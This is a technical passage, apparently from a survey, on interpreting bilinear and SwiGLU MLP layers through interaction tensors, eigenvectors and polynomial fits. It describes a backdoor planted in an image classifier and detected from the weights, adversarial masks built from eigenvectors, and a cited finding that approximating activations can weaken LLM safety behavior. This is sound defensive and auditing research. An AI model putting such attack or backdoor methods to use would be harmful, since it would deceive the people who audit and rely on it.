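Image classifiers are the easiest test of the method because their inputs are pixels and their outputs are classes, both of which we can already interpret. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). In each network, an embedding matrix $E$ turns the pixels $p$ into a vector $x = Ep$, which passes through one bilinear layer and an unembedding.

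For each digit, they took the digit's row of the unembedding as the output direction and split the interaction matrix into eigenvectors. An eigenvector $v$ reads the input as

$$v\cdot x = (E^\top v)\cdot p$$

so $E^\top v$ has one weight per pixel, and we can display it as an image.

Many of these images were interpretable. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The strongest negative eigenvector for 4 responds to a stroke that would turn the digit into a 9. Other negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors mostly pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

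Few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of networks trained from different random starting points had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they weren't specific to one training run.

The negative terms can determine a prediction. On one badly drawn 5, the positive terms for 5, 6 and 8 were about equally strong, and the network classified the digit correctly because the negative terms suppressed 5 the least.

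### Overfitting and attacks read from the weights

A network overfits when it relies on accidental features of its training images. Pearce and colleagues found that networks trained without regularization (measures that discourage overfitting) had top eigenvectors that focused on a few pixels near the edge of the image. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed these artifacts and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had little effect even at high rates. Shifting the training images smoothed the artifacts but did not remove them.

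The paper is inconsistent about whether noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors. According to the main text it does, but measurements in an appendix show the number rising with noise and falling with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The appendix is better evidence because its measurements are direct.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, which are patterns that make the network give a wrong answer when added to an image. Adding a digit's eigenvector itself would also activate similar eigenvectors for other digits, so they used a pattern that activates one eigenvector and none of the others in a chosen set. For example, if two digits have the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the pattern (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second.

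A mask built this way for the digit 3 didn't look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy much more than a random rearrangement of the same mask and pushed predictions towards 3. In a network trained without regularization, masks confined to border pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. Pearce and colleagues needed no images to build the masks, only to test them. The attacks also show that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers.

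The third test was a puzzle from an interpretability contest. A network labels an image "true" if it resembles a hidden target image, or the target with light and dark reversed, and the analyst has to find the rule. For a bilinear network trained on this task, one large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector showed the target. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint, but the network they studied wasn't bilinear, and the method doesn't work on it. The rule also suits a squared term, because squaring ignores sign.

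### A negation circuit in a language model

The middle layers of a language model have no pixels or class labels, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers in their TinyStories model, and used the resulting features to describe those inputs and outputs. As in Sharkey's expansion, the weights then determine how strongly any two input features interact to affect a given output feature.

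One circuit, chosen by hand and described in detail, has an output feature that is active on negations such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good". The circuit computes this feature from two kinds of input feature, those that promote negative words such as "bad" and those for negation words. Input features interact strongly across the two kinds but hardly at all within each kind, so the output feature needs both. If a story leans towards "bad" and the current word is "not", the circuit shifts the prediction for the next word towards "good".

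As in the toy neuron, which also computes an AND, the two eigenvalues largest in magnitude are nearly equal and opposite, at 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the positive term becomes much larger. On inputs where the output feature was active, these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with its true activation, and 0.76 when the activation was large.

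Pearce and colleagues then checked output features more widely in this model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. Approximations using a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and those using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 for most features. All these figures exclude inputs on which the feature is inactive, where the approximation is generally worse.

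The result also depends on the autoencoder. In the 335-million-parameter model, they trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated the features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

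The mean correlation more than tripled while the reconstruction error barely changed. The number of eigenvectors needed for a feature therefore depends partly on the autoencoder that defined the feature, even though the interaction strengths come from the language model's weights.

### A maze-playing agent

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) applied the method to agents that learn simple video games by trial and error. They simplified IMPALA, a standard convolutional network for such agents, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. The bilinear agent performed as well as the ReLU agent on four games, and sometimes better.

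In one game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. To find a meaningful output direction, Oozeer and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the network's internal activations, to detect cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They split the probe's weights into parts and used the strongest part as the output direction for the bilinear layer before the probe. That part accounted for only 30% of the probe's variance, and it took 16 parts to account for 90%.

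The top positive eigenvector responded most strongly at the cheese but also to other patterns. The top negative eigenvector suppressed those other patterns without erasing the response to the cheese, so together the two detected the cheese. However, the probes were nearly perfect on the output of whole blocks, which include a residual connection, and much worse on the bilinear layers inside them. Their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) on those layers were between 0% and 69%, which suggests that much of the information about the cheese bypassed them.

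Removing eigenvectors gave mixed evidence. In the final layer, keeping one eigenvector per action was enough for the agent to solve nearly every maze, although many eigenvalues were large. In the convolutional layers, the agent still solved mazes with one eigenvector per channel, but took longer. Keeping two per channel restored its full performance, but this was guaranteed because each channel is a product of two linear functions of the input. It therefore has only two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping both leaves the layer unchanged.

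Oozeer and colleagues found the network hard to interpret without any data. Even the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly were usually uninformative, unlike those for the digit classifiers.

### Reading several layers together

Dooms and colleagues tested their method for stacked layers on a three-layer SVHN classifier with 256 dimensions per layer and about 85% accuracy. They could drop about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

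The effective number of dimensions at each of the network's four connections was between 83 and 229 when each layer was analysed separately. When the connections were analysed in the context of the whole network, the numbers were 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7. A layer can therefore look complicated by itself even though the rest of the network uses little of what it computes.

Most of the remaining structure was simple. The layers had biases, which act as a constant input and add linear terms. Terms involving this constant made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' interaction matrices, so these layers mostly summed patterns such as edges and rough digit shapes, and the last layer did most of the multiplying. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels with ordinary matrix multiplication, and the results looked like digits.

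This interpretation came from the weights alone, but the near-linearity made it possible. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have more complex interactions between layers, which will be harder to interpret.

### Comparing two networks without data

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the tensor to measure how similar two networks are. Comparing raw weights can mislead, because layers with different weights can compute the same function. Comparing outputs avoids this problem but covers only the inputs the analyst tries.

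Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity of two networks' outputs, averaged over random inputs $x$ with independent normal entries:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|B(x)\|^2}}$$

It equals 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. Since the outputs are polynomials, the averages have exact formulas in terms of the weights, and nobody has to sample any inputs. For two bilinear layers with one output each and symmetric interaction matrices $Q$ and $R$,

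$$\mathbb{E}[(x^\top Qx)(x^\top Rx)] = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(QR) + \mathrm{tr}(Q)\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For deeper networks, the calculation proceeds layer by layer without writing out the full tensor.

For example, the similarity between the toy neuron's function, $x_1x_2$, and its positive eigenvector term alone, $(x_1+x_2)^2/4$, is $0.5/\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.58. The numerator in the formula is 0.5, and the two averages in the denominator are 1 and 0.75.

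Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a one-layer SVHN classifier. They continued training it with a small black diamond stamped on 10% of the images and labeled those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" on 96% of stamped images, while its test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The researchers then compared checkpoints from before and after the change. The score below is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides, so a higher score means a clearer signal of the change.

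| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the "9" output only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity picked up the backdoor without any images and pointed to the affected class. Outputs on images stamped with the trigger gave a stronger signal, but an auditor would need to know the trigger already. Tensor similarity needs a trusted earlier checkpoint for comparison, and it can show that a network's function changed but not whether the change is harmful.

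Two other experiments tracked networks during ordinary training. When Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues dropped the digit 9 from the training set, the part of the tensor for "9" again resembled its state from before the network had learned that digit. The function computed by a bilinear layer trained to add numbers modulo 113 kept changing after the layer's accuracy on unseen sums had jumped from chance to perfect.

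The language model was a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity showed distinct phases in its training that were less distinct under other measures. However, the model has no MLP layers, so this result provides no evidence about gated MLPs in language models.

The normally distributed inputs cover directions that clean data never reaches, which is why the measure can detect a hidden trigger. But they also give weight to directions that no real input takes, so a low similarity may not reflect a difference that matters in use.

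### Curved features in ordinary models

Bilinear layers can also be used to study models that aren't bilinear. A feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, but some concepts may lie on curves. For example, if a model places years around a circle, a flat boundary can only cut off part of the circle, whereas $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value all the way around.

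Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose features are products of two readings, $z_i = (l_i\cdot x)(r_i\cdot x)$. The autoencoder rebuilds the matrix of all products $x_jx_k$ instead of the vector $x$. This matrix is large, but for an input of length 1 the squared error reduces to

$$1 - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,(l_i\cdot l_j)(r_i\cdot r_j)$$

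so training never has to write the matrix out. Training on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B took about ten minutes on one consumer GPU.

A further matrix inside the autoencoder shows which features work together. Dooms and Gauderis combined such features into one quadratic form, took its three strongest eigenvectors, and plotted real activations in that three-dimensional space. The first digits of years formed a circle that wasn't centered on the origin. Of about 50 candidates they inspected, roughly half showed some nonlinear structure, and the rest looked like ordinary directions. One feature from an unselected sample covered two unrelated groups of words, one with words like "global" and "world" and the other with words like "believe" and "think".

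In 2026, Dooms and colleagues extended the work to Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters and compared three kinds of feature. Features made of a single squared reading reconstructed the activations worst, sparse combinations of squares did better, and unrestricted quadratic forms did best. Five dimensions captured most of the sparse combinations well, but the unrestricted forms used many dimensions. The low-dimensional shapes are therefore partly a product of the method, since they appeared only when the training setup required them.

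Individual features were also unstable. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity agreed on 15% to 50% of their individual features by one measure. Those with close sparsity were more than 90% similar when compared as whole systems. The overall space that an autoencoder finds is more trustworthy than any single feature in it.

Researchers can read the shapes from the autoencoder's weights, but the method still needs data because the autoencoder learned those weights from the language model's activations. The shapes exist in the activations, but whether the model uses them remains untested, because neither study varied the activations along a curved feature to see whether the model's output changed accordingly.

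### Small models and borrowed names

The largest bilinear models in these experiments are Riggs's, with about 500 million parameters, apart from a pretrained model that Pearce and colleagues converted by finetuning. Riggs tested his models' performance but didn't interpret them. Muse Glimmer has about 50 times as many parameters. No developer has publicly reported deploying a large language model with bilinear MLP layers. In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues still named their work's dependence on polynomial networks as its main limitation, because it rules out most leading models.

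In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of works, all very recent, that analyse language models through this kind of structure. Riggs argues that polynomial models could be useful even if they never match the leading models, for example as smaller models for single tasks such as driving, where reliability matters more than general ability.

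For both the maze agent and the TinyStories model, researchers could compute exact interactions between directions from the weights, but they had learned the directions from data. A larger model would not solve this problem of naming a layer's inputs and outputs.

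## How well does a bilinear formula fit a trained SwiGLU layer?

Splitting a layer into eigenvectors tells us about SwiGLU models only if a bilinear formula comes close to what their layers compute. The simplest such formula leaves out Swish. On the input (2, 3), it gives 6 for the toy neuron instead of 5.28, an error of 13.5%. The error depends on the gate reading $g$, and the best bilinear formula for small $g$ differs from the best one for large $g$.

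### Small and large gate readings

Near zero, we can replace Swish with the first terms of its Taylor series:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g^2}{4} - \frac{g^4}{48} + \dots$$

Multiplying by the up reading gives $a \approx \tfrac12 gu + \tfrac14 g^2u$. The first term is a bilinear neuron scaled by $\tfrac12$. The second is a product of three readings of the input, so no interaction matrix can represent it.

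For large positive $g$, the activation is close to $gu$, at full strength. The exact activation is $\sigma(g)\,gu$, so $gu$ is too large by a factor of $1 + e^{-g}$. The error is 37% at $g = 1$ and 0.7% at $g = 5$. For large negative $g$, the activation is close to zero. The table compares the formulas for the toy neuron with $u = 3$:

| $g$ | Exact | $\tfrac12 gu$ | $\tfrac12 gu + \tfrac14 g^2u$ | $gu$ if open, 0 if closed |
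|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.10 | −7.5 | 11.25 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.57 | −0.75 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.28 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 14.90 | 7.5 | 26.25 | 15 |

More Taylor terms would not help at ±5, because the series converges only when $|g|$ is below $\pi$.

The formula in the last column is a ReGLU neuron. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, points out that a ReGLU neuron is exactly quadratic when its gate is open, so a ReGLU layer is piecewise quadratic. Each combination of open and closed gates has its own quadratic formula, and therefore its own interaction tensor. A SwiGLU neuron differs from the ReGLU neuron with the same weights by at most $0.278\,|u|$, so a SwiGLU layer is also roughly piecewise quadratic, with smooth transitions between the pieces.

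### Expanding around a typical gate reading

If a neuron's gate reading usually stays near some value $g_0$, we can use the tangent to Swish at that point:

$$a \approx \mathrm{Swish}'(g_0)\,gu + \big[\mathrm{Swish}(g_0) - g_0\,\mathrm{Swish}'(g_0)\big]\,u$$

The bracket is a constant, so the formula now has a linear term that uses only the up vector. This term can be included in the interaction matrix in the same way as a bias. At $g_0 = 2$ the formula is $1.09\,gu - 0.42\,u$. At $(g, u) = (3, 3)$ it gives 8.56, and the exact activation is 8.57. At $(-1, 3)$ it gives −4.53, while the exact activation is −0.81.

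Most gates are closed on a given token, so a negative $g_0$ is often more realistic. At Swish's minimum the slope is zero, so the product term disappears and the neuron is approximately linear, with $a \approx -0.278\,u$. If the neuron's up and down vectors align, this linear term is the damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method for Llama 3.2 that holds the Swish output at its exact value for one input. The layer is then linear and reproduces the original output on that input, but each input needs its own matrix.

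### The part that is exactly bilinear

One half of the neuron needs no approximation. Since $\sigma(g) + \sigma(-g) = 1$, it follows that $\mathrm{Swish}(g) - \mathrm{Swish}(-g) = g$. Reversing the input $x$ reverses both readings, so the neuron's activations on $x$ and $-x$ add up to

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u - \mathrm{Swish}(-g)\,u = gu$$

The toy neuron's activations on (2, 3) and (−2, −3) are 5.28 and 0.72, which add up to 6, the product of 2 and 3. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves that the two activations add up to the product when both branches receive the same number.

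Any function is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when the input is negated, and an odd part, which changes sign. In a SwiGLU layer without biases, each neuron's even part is exactly $\tfrac12 gu$ and its odd part is $\tfrac12 g\tanh(g/2)\,u$. The layer's even part is therefore half the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights. A bilinear layer without biases can't represent any of the odd part. The same is true of GEGLU and ReGLU, except that the odd part has a different formula.

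This means that a SwiGLU neuron no longer gives equal outputs at opposite points along an eigenvector. The toy neuron's positive eigenvector is (1, 1). A bilinear neuron gives 4 at both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), but the SwiGLU neuron gives 3.52 and 0.48. These still sum to 4, and the gate determines how that total is split between the two points.

The blogger guydar describes the same relationship in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc.*, writing a Llama MLP as its matching bilinear layer with each neuron's term multiplied by $\sigma(g)$. The follow-up post, *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, proves that a strong direction of the bilinear layer keeps at least half its strength in the SwiGLU layer, for inputs along either that direction or its opposite. The proof lets the input grow without limit, so every $\sigma(g)$ goes to 0 or 1.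 But RMS normalization keeps inputs at a fixed length, so the result seems useless in practice.

The sum rule removes this restriction. The outputs at the two ends add up to the bilinear output at any length, so one of them must be at least half of it. But the SwiGLU layer may still have stronger directions that the bilinear layer lacks, as guydar notes, and real inputs may occur only near the weaker end.

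### One direction for each pole

A neuron's strong activations come from open gates, where $a \approx gu$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used this to assign a single input direction to each pole. They wanted to compare neurons with transcoder features, which each read one direction. Transcoders are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer.

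Their derivation starts from the gradient. For large $g$, Swish is close to $g$ and its slope is close to 1, so

$$\nabla a \approx u\,w_g + g\,w_u$$

This points along $w_u + w_g$ if $u$ and $g$ are about equal, and along $w_u - w_g$ if $u$ is about $-g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders for the positive and negative poles. For the toy neuron they are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are also the directions of its two eigenvectors.

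The match with the eigenvectors depends on the gate and up vectors having equal lengths. Doubling the toy neuron's up vector and halving its down vector leaves its output unchanged but rotates $w_u + w_g$ by 18 degrees, from (1, 1) to (1, 2). Scaling both vectors to length 1 before adding them avoids this, and the sum then points in the direction in which an input of fixed length makes $gu$ largest.

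The two encoders, $w_u + w_g$ and $w_u - w_g$, have dot product $|w_u|^2 - |w_g|^2$, so they are also perpendicular only when the up and gate vectors have equal length. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that the encoders are nearly perpendicular because the gate and up vectors are, but perpendicular gate and up vectors of lengths 1 and 2 give encoders with a cosine of 0.6 in absolute value.

The gradient also varies between inputs of the same pole. At (2, 3), the toy neuron's exact gradient is (3.27, 1.76), 17 degrees from (1, 1). At (3, 1.85), where the activation is almost the same, the gradient is (2.01, 2.86), 10 degrees from (1, 1) on the other side.

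Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the average direction on strong activations for 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a GEGLU model. They report that it "roughly matches" the predicted encoders. Averaging can hide variation, however. The toy neuron's two gradients lie on opposite sides of (1, 1), yet their average is within 4 degrees of it. The study also left out weak activations, so the match is untested there.

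Even a perfectly accurate encoder gives only the direction that the neuron responds to most, and leaves out the requirement that both readings be nonzero. For example, the inputs (2, 2) and (4, 0) have the same dot product with (1, 1), but the toy neuron's activation is 3.52 on the first and 0 on the second.

### Fitting a polynomial without data

We can find the quadratic formula with the smallest average squared error instead of choosing a gate value by hand. This requires an assumption about how the inputs are distributed. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) assumes that they follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. This is the least specific distribution with that mean and covariance, so the fit can't pick up finer details of a particular dataset.

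The best coefficients depend on averages, such as the average of the layer's output times an input coordinate. When the inputs are normally distributed, the weighted sums a neuron computes from them are too, which lets Belrose and Rigg reduce each average to integrals over a single variable. They derive the formulas for both ordinary and gated layers.

For one SwiGLU neuron, the result is short. Suppose that $g$ and $u$ are independent and normally distributed, and that $u$ has mean zero. The best quadratic formula is then

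$$a \approx \beta\,gu + c\,u, \qquad \beta = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Swish}'(g)], \qquad c = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Swish}(g)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[g]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the average slope of Swish over the gate readings that occur. The table shows the result when $g$ has a standard deviation of 1:

| Mean of $g$ | Tokens with a closed gate | $\beta$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | −0.01 | 79% |
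| −1 | 84% | 0.18 | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.01 | over 99% |

When the mean is zero, the best coefficient is exactly one half. For a whole layer, if each input is as likely as its negative, the quadratic part of the best fit is half the interaction tensor of the matching bilinear layer, whatever the covariance. The two therefore have the same eigenvectors.

Real gate readings are not centered on zero. The shares of closed gates that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured fall between the second and third rows. With off-center readings, the best bilinear fit gives neurons with mostly closed gates much less weight than other neurons, which changes the layer's eigenvectors.

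The average fit in the first row is misleading. The formula explains 79% of the variance, almost as much as in the third row, but it contains almost no product. It is a linear formula for the neuron's small activations when its gate is closed. On the rare input with $g = 1$ and $u = 3$, it gives −0.69, while the exact activation is 2.19. The 2% of tokens that the formula gets wrong are probably the important ones for understanding what this neuron detects.

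Belrose and Rigg tested their method only on an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits. The quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fit also captured directions the network relied on. Removing 4 of the 784 input dimensions, chosen from the linear fit, lowered accuracy below 50%. Removing 10 brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits.

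This is good evidence that the method works on MNIST, but Belrose and Rigg didn't test gated layers and left transformers to future work. Computation is another obstacle, because MNIST images have 307,720 distinct pairs of pixels and an exact quadratic fit needs a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. They avoided this by starting from the solution for independent standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and then improving it with sampled data.

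### Finetuning a SwiGLU model into a bilinear one

A trained model can also adapt to a bilinear formula. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter, $\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z) = z\,\sigma(\beta z)$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient above). Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the usual Swish, while $\beta = 0$ gives $z/2$, so each neuron becomes $\tfrac12 gu$, its even part.

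TinyLlama-1.1B was converted on a single GPU. One run set $\beta$ to 0 immediately, and another lowered it gradually from 1 to 0. Both runs reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens of web text, whereas the original model had trained on 3 trillion tokens.

| Model | Finetuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original SwiGLU | none | 2.559 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
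| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |
| SwiGLU | 105 million | 2.294 |

The fair comparison for the bilinear model is the finetuned SwiGLU model in the last row. The bilinear model has a lower loss than the original, but the original had trained on a different mix of text, so any finetuning on the new text would lower the loss. The bilinear model gave the correct next token about 14% less probability than the finetuned SwiGLU model after 105 million tokens and 6% less after 500 million. It was still improving at 500 million tokens, whereas the SwiGLU model had stopped improving by 105 million.

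The conversion reduces performance only slightly, but it changes the weights. Pearce and colleagues warn that it may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear model instead of studying it as a substitute for the original.

Another option is a gate function designed to stay close to the bilinear case. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, use approximately

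$$f(g) = \frac{g - 0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)}{1 + 0.5\,|g|}$$

where sgn is the sign. This gate grows more slowly as $g$ moves away from zero and levels off at ±2. Reversing $g$ reverses $f(g)$, so unlike a SwiGLU neuron, a neuron with this gate gives the same output on $x$ and $-x$.

In image classifiers, Abohwo and Mosen found that the most important eigenvectors from the new layer's weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. They computed the eigenvectors from the weights alone, ignoring the gate function, and didn't measure how much of the new layer's output the eigenvectors explain. In small language models trained on TinyStories, the final losses were 1.902 for the new gate, 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for the bilinear layer.

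### Polynomial gates in Llama and Gemma

Researchers who run models on encrypted data replace Swish because fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers, but not to compute the exponential in Swish. Swish is exactly $g/2$ plus a function of $g^2$, so Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, keep the first part and approximate only the second with a polynomial.

They made this replacement in Llama-3.2-3B, and in Gemma-4-E2B with GELU in place of Swish, without changing any weights. With their middle setting, accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose from 63.3% to 63.4% in Llama and stayed within 0.1 points in Gemma. Gemma's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose by about 0.2% on two text datasets. The coarsest setting lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.7 points.

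These models therefore don't need the exact shape of Swish, but the polynomials have far too high a degree for an interaction tensor. Between −5 and 5, Li and colleagues' polynomial for Swish has degree 6 at a tolerance of 0.01 and degree 14 at 0.001. Between −20 and 20, it has degree 46 at a tolerance of 0.001. A bilinear layer with biases has a gate of degree 1, and the best such gate between −5 and 5, $g/2 + 1.23$, has an error of up to 1.23. With a gate of degree 14, the neuron has degree 15, and a tensor for a 512-dimensional stream would have about $10^{40}$ entries for each output.

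### Where the errors fall

A small change in average accuracy or loss can hide large changes on particular inputs. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) warns that approximating activation functions, including with polynomials, can weaken a model's safety behavior.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, studied how such errors are spread across layers and tokens in ungated models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Balogh replaced one MLP layer at a time with its best linear fit, which is even simpler than a bilinear formula. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised perplexity by only 1.9% for layer 10, but by 513% for layer 0.

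Even in the layers where the linear map added little loss, most of the added loss came from a small number of tokens. On most tokens the linear map did almost as well as the full layer. Balogh couldn't identify the exceptions from the token alone, because whether a token needed the nonlinearity depended mostly on its context. Of the tokens that seemed to need the full layer in one sample of Wikipedia text and also appeared in a second sample, only 31.5% still needed it there.

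Balogh didn't study gated models, but a bilinear formula makes the same kind of error on the SwiGLU neuron with a mean gate reading of −2, concentrated on the few tokens that open its gate. An analyst can check for this in a SwiGLU layer by measuring the formula's error separately on tokens with open and closed gates.

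## Do the neurons of a gated layer form a privileged basis?

Comparing a neuron's vectors, turning them into word lists and fitting a formula to its activation all treat the neuron as a natural unit. This makes sense only if the neurons are more than a convenient way to write the layer down. Researchers ask whether the neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the computation itself distinguishes from other axes.

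*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains the idea of a privileged basis with word embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read the embeddings, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay the same. So we have no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

### Rotating the hidden units

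The same argument applies to the hidden units of a linear layer, which computes $W_{down}W_{up}\,x$. For any rotation $R$,

$$(W_{down}R^\top)(R\,W_{up}) = W_{down}W_{up}$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. The rotated layer has different hidden units and the same output.

An entry-by-entry product breaks this argument. Consider a bilinear layer with two neurons, one computing $x_1x_2$ and the other $x_3x_4$. Rotating the gate readings and the up readings by 45 degrees gives two new neurons:

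$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_3)(x_2+x_4) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(x_1-x_3)(x_2-x_4)$$

On the input (2, 3, 0, 0) the original activations are 6 and 0, and on (0, 0, 2, 3) they are 0 and 6. The rotated activations are 3 and 3 on both inputs, so the rotated layer gives the same output on both, whatever its down vectors are. It therefore can't reproduce the original layer unless the two original neurons have the same down vector.

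### Changes that leave the function intact

Some changes to the weights still preserve the output on every input:

| Change | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU and GEGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiply $w_u$ by any nonzero $c$ and divide $w_d$ by $c$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiply $w_g$ by a positive $c$ and divide $w_d$ by $c$ | yes | yes | no |
| Reverse $w_g$ and $w_d$ | yes | no | no |
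| Swap $w_g$ and $w_u$ | yes | no | no |

The case $c = -1$ in the second row flips the signs of the up and down vectors together. The third row works for ReGLU because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. Swish doesn't have this property. If we double the toy neuron's gate vector and halve its down vector, the neuron adds $5.89\,w_d$ to the stream on (2, 3) instead of $5.28\,w_d$. So in a SwiGLU layer, rescaling the down vector can't compensate for a change in the length of the gate vector, as it can for the up vector.

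All these changes turn each neuron into a rescaled, reversed or renumbered version of itself, and none of them mixes two neurons together.

### Could other neurons compute the same function?

The table doesn't rule out replacing all the neurons at once with a different set. For a bilinear layer, we can study this through the interaction tensor, which is a sum of one simple term per neuron:

$$B = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_d^{(n)} \otimes w_g^{(n)} \otimes w_u^{(n)}$$

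A matrix generally has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, as the rotated linear layer shows, but a three-way array often has only one. In 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a condition that guarantees this. Define the k-rank of a set of vectors as the largest $k$ for which every choice of $k$ vectors from the set is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. If the gate, up and down vectors have k-ranks $k_g$, $k_u$ and $k_d$, the sum is unique apart from reordering and rescaling whenever

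$$k_g + k_u + k_d \ge 2N + 2$$

In the two-neuron example, if the down vectors point in different directions, all three k-ranks are 2, and their sum of 6 is the minimum the condition requires for two neurons. If both neurons have the same down vector, $k_d$ falls to 1 and the condition fails. The rotated neurons can then replace the originals, because the original and rotated products both sum to $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$.

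Kruskal's condition is too strict for realistic layers. A k-rank can't exceed the width of the residual stream, so the condition covers at most about 1.5 neurons per dimension, while gated layers usually have 8/3 or more. With Muse Glimmer's dimensions, the left side of the inequality is at most 19,968, but it would have to be at least 39,938.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and later results hold for almost all choices of weights rather than all of them. Chiantini and Ottaviani proved in 2012 that if the width is between $2^m$ and $2^{m+1}$, almost every sum of up to $2^{2m-2}$ terms has a unique decomposition. For Muse Glimmer's width, the limit is about 4.2 million neurons, 210 times the number in a layer. The exceptions include layers in which neurons share down vectors, and training could in principle favor such exceptions.

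These theorems apply to the tensor with separate gate and up indices, but a bilinear layer's outputs determine only the tensor's symmetric part. In that part, each neuron contributes the quadratic form $gu$. A product of two linear functions factors in only one way, up to order and scale, so a neuron's quadratic form determines its two reading vectors. It is harder to show that the layer's output splits into such products in only one way.

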